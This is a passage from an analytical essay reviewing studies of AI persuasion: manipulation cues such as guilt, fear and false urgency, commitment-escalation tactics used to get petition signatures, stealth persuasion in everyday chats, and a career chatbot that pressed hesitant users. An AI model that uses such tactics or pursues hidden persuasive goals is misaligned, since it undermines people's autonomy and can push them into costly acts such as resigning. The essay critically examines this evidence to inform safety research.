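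### More manipulation, much the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs and actions change. They measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where a judge model checked every reply for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other people and sources
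- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. (With simulated users, the rates were more than twice as high.)

In the policy task, the explicitly steered AI did not get clearly better results than the other version, which suggests that these cues were not what persuaded people. It strengthened beliefs in 56% of cases, and the other version did so in 55%. About 40% of participants signed the petition after one and 39% after the other, and about 15% donated in both groups. Explicit steering had a larger effect on some beliefs in finance and health, but nobody counted the cues in those domains.

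Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting. To test whether the cues caused these differences, researchers would have to assign single cues at random.

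Errors by the judge model could also hide a link. The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by academic experts, but only 57.3% accurate against human labels on a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople on difficult cases, but the agreement score was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such errors probably can't explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, but the correlations for single cues are much less reliable.

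The AI-led share also measures propensity. Two assistants could propose equally heavy steps equally often and still differ greatly in how many people they lead to resign. Reducing the share reduces the attempts, which is worth doing for its own sake, but a developer can't assume that fewer people will follow the assistant's proposals.

### The route to the request

None of the eight cues is a sequence of growing requests. In version A of the resignation conversation, the judge would probably find none of the cues in the offer of a letter or the suggestion to tell a colleague. The policy task did include a short sequence of growing requests, from stating an opinion to signing a petition to donating. But the experimenters set that sequence and used it for every group, so the results can't show what effect it had.

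The study also had no group that talked to an AI without a hidden goal, so some of the advantage over the cards may come from conversation itself. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive formats persuaded more than single messages, with other factors held constant.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which an AI was told to build up commitments. Chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. The second of the paper's two studies compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each. Under "Commitment Escalation", the AI led participants through increasingly strong verbal commitments, from shared values to stated intentions to an explicit pledge. This strategy raised the signing rate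 by 20.6 percentage points over a control group that chatted about an unrelated subject such as recycling. Giving facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

The ladder worked, but so did every other approach tested. Its lead over plain facts was 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about four points for groups of this size. More importantly, no group talked to an AI that discussed the same material and then asked for the signature without building up to it. The 20.6 points are therefore the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, and it is unknown how much of that effect came from the gradual build-up.

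The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. Someone who half wants to leave a job may therefore be easier to lead into resigning than a contented colleague, even if their view of the job barely changes. The strategies that changed opinions most were also not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points, so experiments that measure only opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do.

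### Twenty-two people who said no

A smaller experiment did vary the order of requests. In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021) had German participants ask a bank's chatbot about using a debit card abroad. The chatbot then asked whether they would fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. In half of the conditions, it asked for a star rating first. With a plainly worded chatbot, 77% agreed to the questionnaire when the rating came first and 63% when there was no rating. With a chattier one called Alex, the rates were 95% and 84%.

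This looks like the foot-in-the-door effect in a chat window, but the researchers had removed 22 people who refused to give a rating. Leaving them out makes the small request look more effective, as it would have in the soap survey. The group sizes aren't reported, but if they were about equal and all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement would be roughly 64% with the small request and 74% without it. The true figure lies between that and the published result, so the experiment doesn't show whether the small request raised or lowered agreement.

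### After the conversation ends

Most of these experiments measure people's responses minutes after the conversation ends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also measured them months later. It found that AI changed opinions on British policy more than world-class debaters did, and raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers when asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable.

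That decay is reassuring about opinions but much less so about acts that people can't take back, such as resigning from a job, because these remain in effect after the person's enthusiasm fades.

The donation experiment also gives a reason not to rely on users to report escalation. Participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the fundraisers on questions about escalating commitments. But the AI's instructions were to give facts about what a donation achieves, and participants rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. People who had been convinced seem to have agreed with every description of how it happened.

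Repeated influence can also wear off. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while a persuader pushed one answer to each. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with paid human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader was pushing a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people learned that Claude was unreliable. A person being led towards resigning gets no such feedback, because the list, the draft and the talk with the colleague can all go well.

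Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 American voters who used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this stealth group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single open argument with a chatbot. The main obstacle was that 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations.

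This is good evidence that a company can't easily slip a political opinion into people's ordinary chats. It is weaker evidence about a conversation like version A, where the person brings up the subject and the AI doesn't have to find a way to introduce it.

The closest match to the resignation conversation is a trial of career counselling by chatbot. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 turns from two studies in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a form. In the larger study, people who had used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had used the form. Unlike the form, which asked for each decision once, the agent asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most reported the most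 doubt at the end.

Pressing for a decision may therefore backfire, as reactance theory predicts. But the pressure was not randomised, so doubtful people may also have hesitated more and received more pressure as a result. Either way, the transcripts would have misled an observer, because individual sessions tended to end in firmer plans even though the people who used the agent finished the programme less settled than the others. A monitor that infers growing commitment from what someone types in a session could be wrong about what they think a few days later.

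### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI-led escalation would randomly assign participants to an AI that builds up to a final request in small steps or one that makes the same request directly, and keep everything else the same. The requested act has to cost something, do no harm and be easy to undo. One possibility is a £10 deposit on an evening class, which participants pay out of a £20 bonus and can reclaim within two weeks.

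The stepwise AI would ask the person to name something they would like to learn, then to choose an evening class, then to pick a starting date, and finally to pay the deposit. The direct AI would talk about evening classes for just as long and give the same facts, then suggest a suitable class and date itself and ask for the deposit in the same words. If it didn't suggest a class and date, the stepwise group would be more likely to pay simply because they had already chosen theirs.

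Every participant should hear the final request, including those who turned down an earlier step, and the analysis should count each participant in the group they were assigned to. That avoids the problem with the 22 missing bank customers.

Suppose that 20% pay when the AI asks directly, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 28%. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[(0.20)(0.80)+(0.28)(0.72)\big]}{(0.28-0.20)^2} \approx 443$$

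The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. So the experiment needs about 440 people per group, or 490 if one in ten drops out, which is a small sample for this field.

Eight points may be optimistic, though. If the true difference were 4.4 points, the gap between the ladder and plain facts in the petition study, each group would need about 1,400 people. The experiment might also find no influence at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, and neither AI nor human advice changed what they gave. A pilot should first check that the AI can sell evening classes at all. Shopping experiments suggest it could. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.1% of people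 chose a sponsored book when a chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% in the least affected group.

A third group, whose AI answers questions about the classes but waits for the person to propose each step, could show whether it matters who leads. Fewer people would probably pay, but it would be more interesting to compare how many change their minds afterwards. For example, if 28% of the stepwise group paid and 9% of the whole group later took the refund, while 20% of the direct group paid and 1% took it, both groups would end with 19% enrolled. The small steps would then have added only commitments that people undid as soon as they could, which would be worrying for acts that can't be undone.

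### Acts that no experiment may induce

The refund makes this experiment acceptable, but it also makes paying the deposit less like resigning from a job. People may agree more readily to something they can reverse, or small steps may persuade them to risk £10 but not a salary. Researchers could shorten the refund period from a month to an hour and see whether the stepwise AI's advantage grows or shrinks as the deposit gets harder to recover. That would show a trend for deposits, but applying it to career decisions would be guesswork.

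Researchers can't close the gap by raising the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so their study uses small sums and invented supplements. Even small stakes raise problems of consent. A participant who knows that the AI will lead them on by small steps is no longer in the situation under study, so researchers usually get general consent and explain the rest later. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed participants only after the signed petition had gone to the campaigning organisation. Debriefing that late seems tolerable for a petition about protecting trees, but it wouldn't be if participants had sent a message to an estranged parent.

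Researchers can still study serious decisions by randomly assigning a safeguard instead of added pressure. Among consenting users who already discuss leaving their jobs with an assistant, half would keep the ordinary version and half would get one that asks what they want before it proposes a bigger commitment. The study would measure whether users actually resign, and nobody would face more pressure than they would have anyway.

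Such a trial would have to be large because few people resign in any month. If 4% of the first group resigned and the altered assistant reduced that to 3%, detecting the difference would take about 5,300 people per group. The researchers would also have to ask everyone, perhaps a year later, whether they were glad they had stayed or left, because a fall in resignations could mean either that the assistant had stopped leading people out of jobs they wanted to keep or that it had talked them into staying in jobs they should have left.
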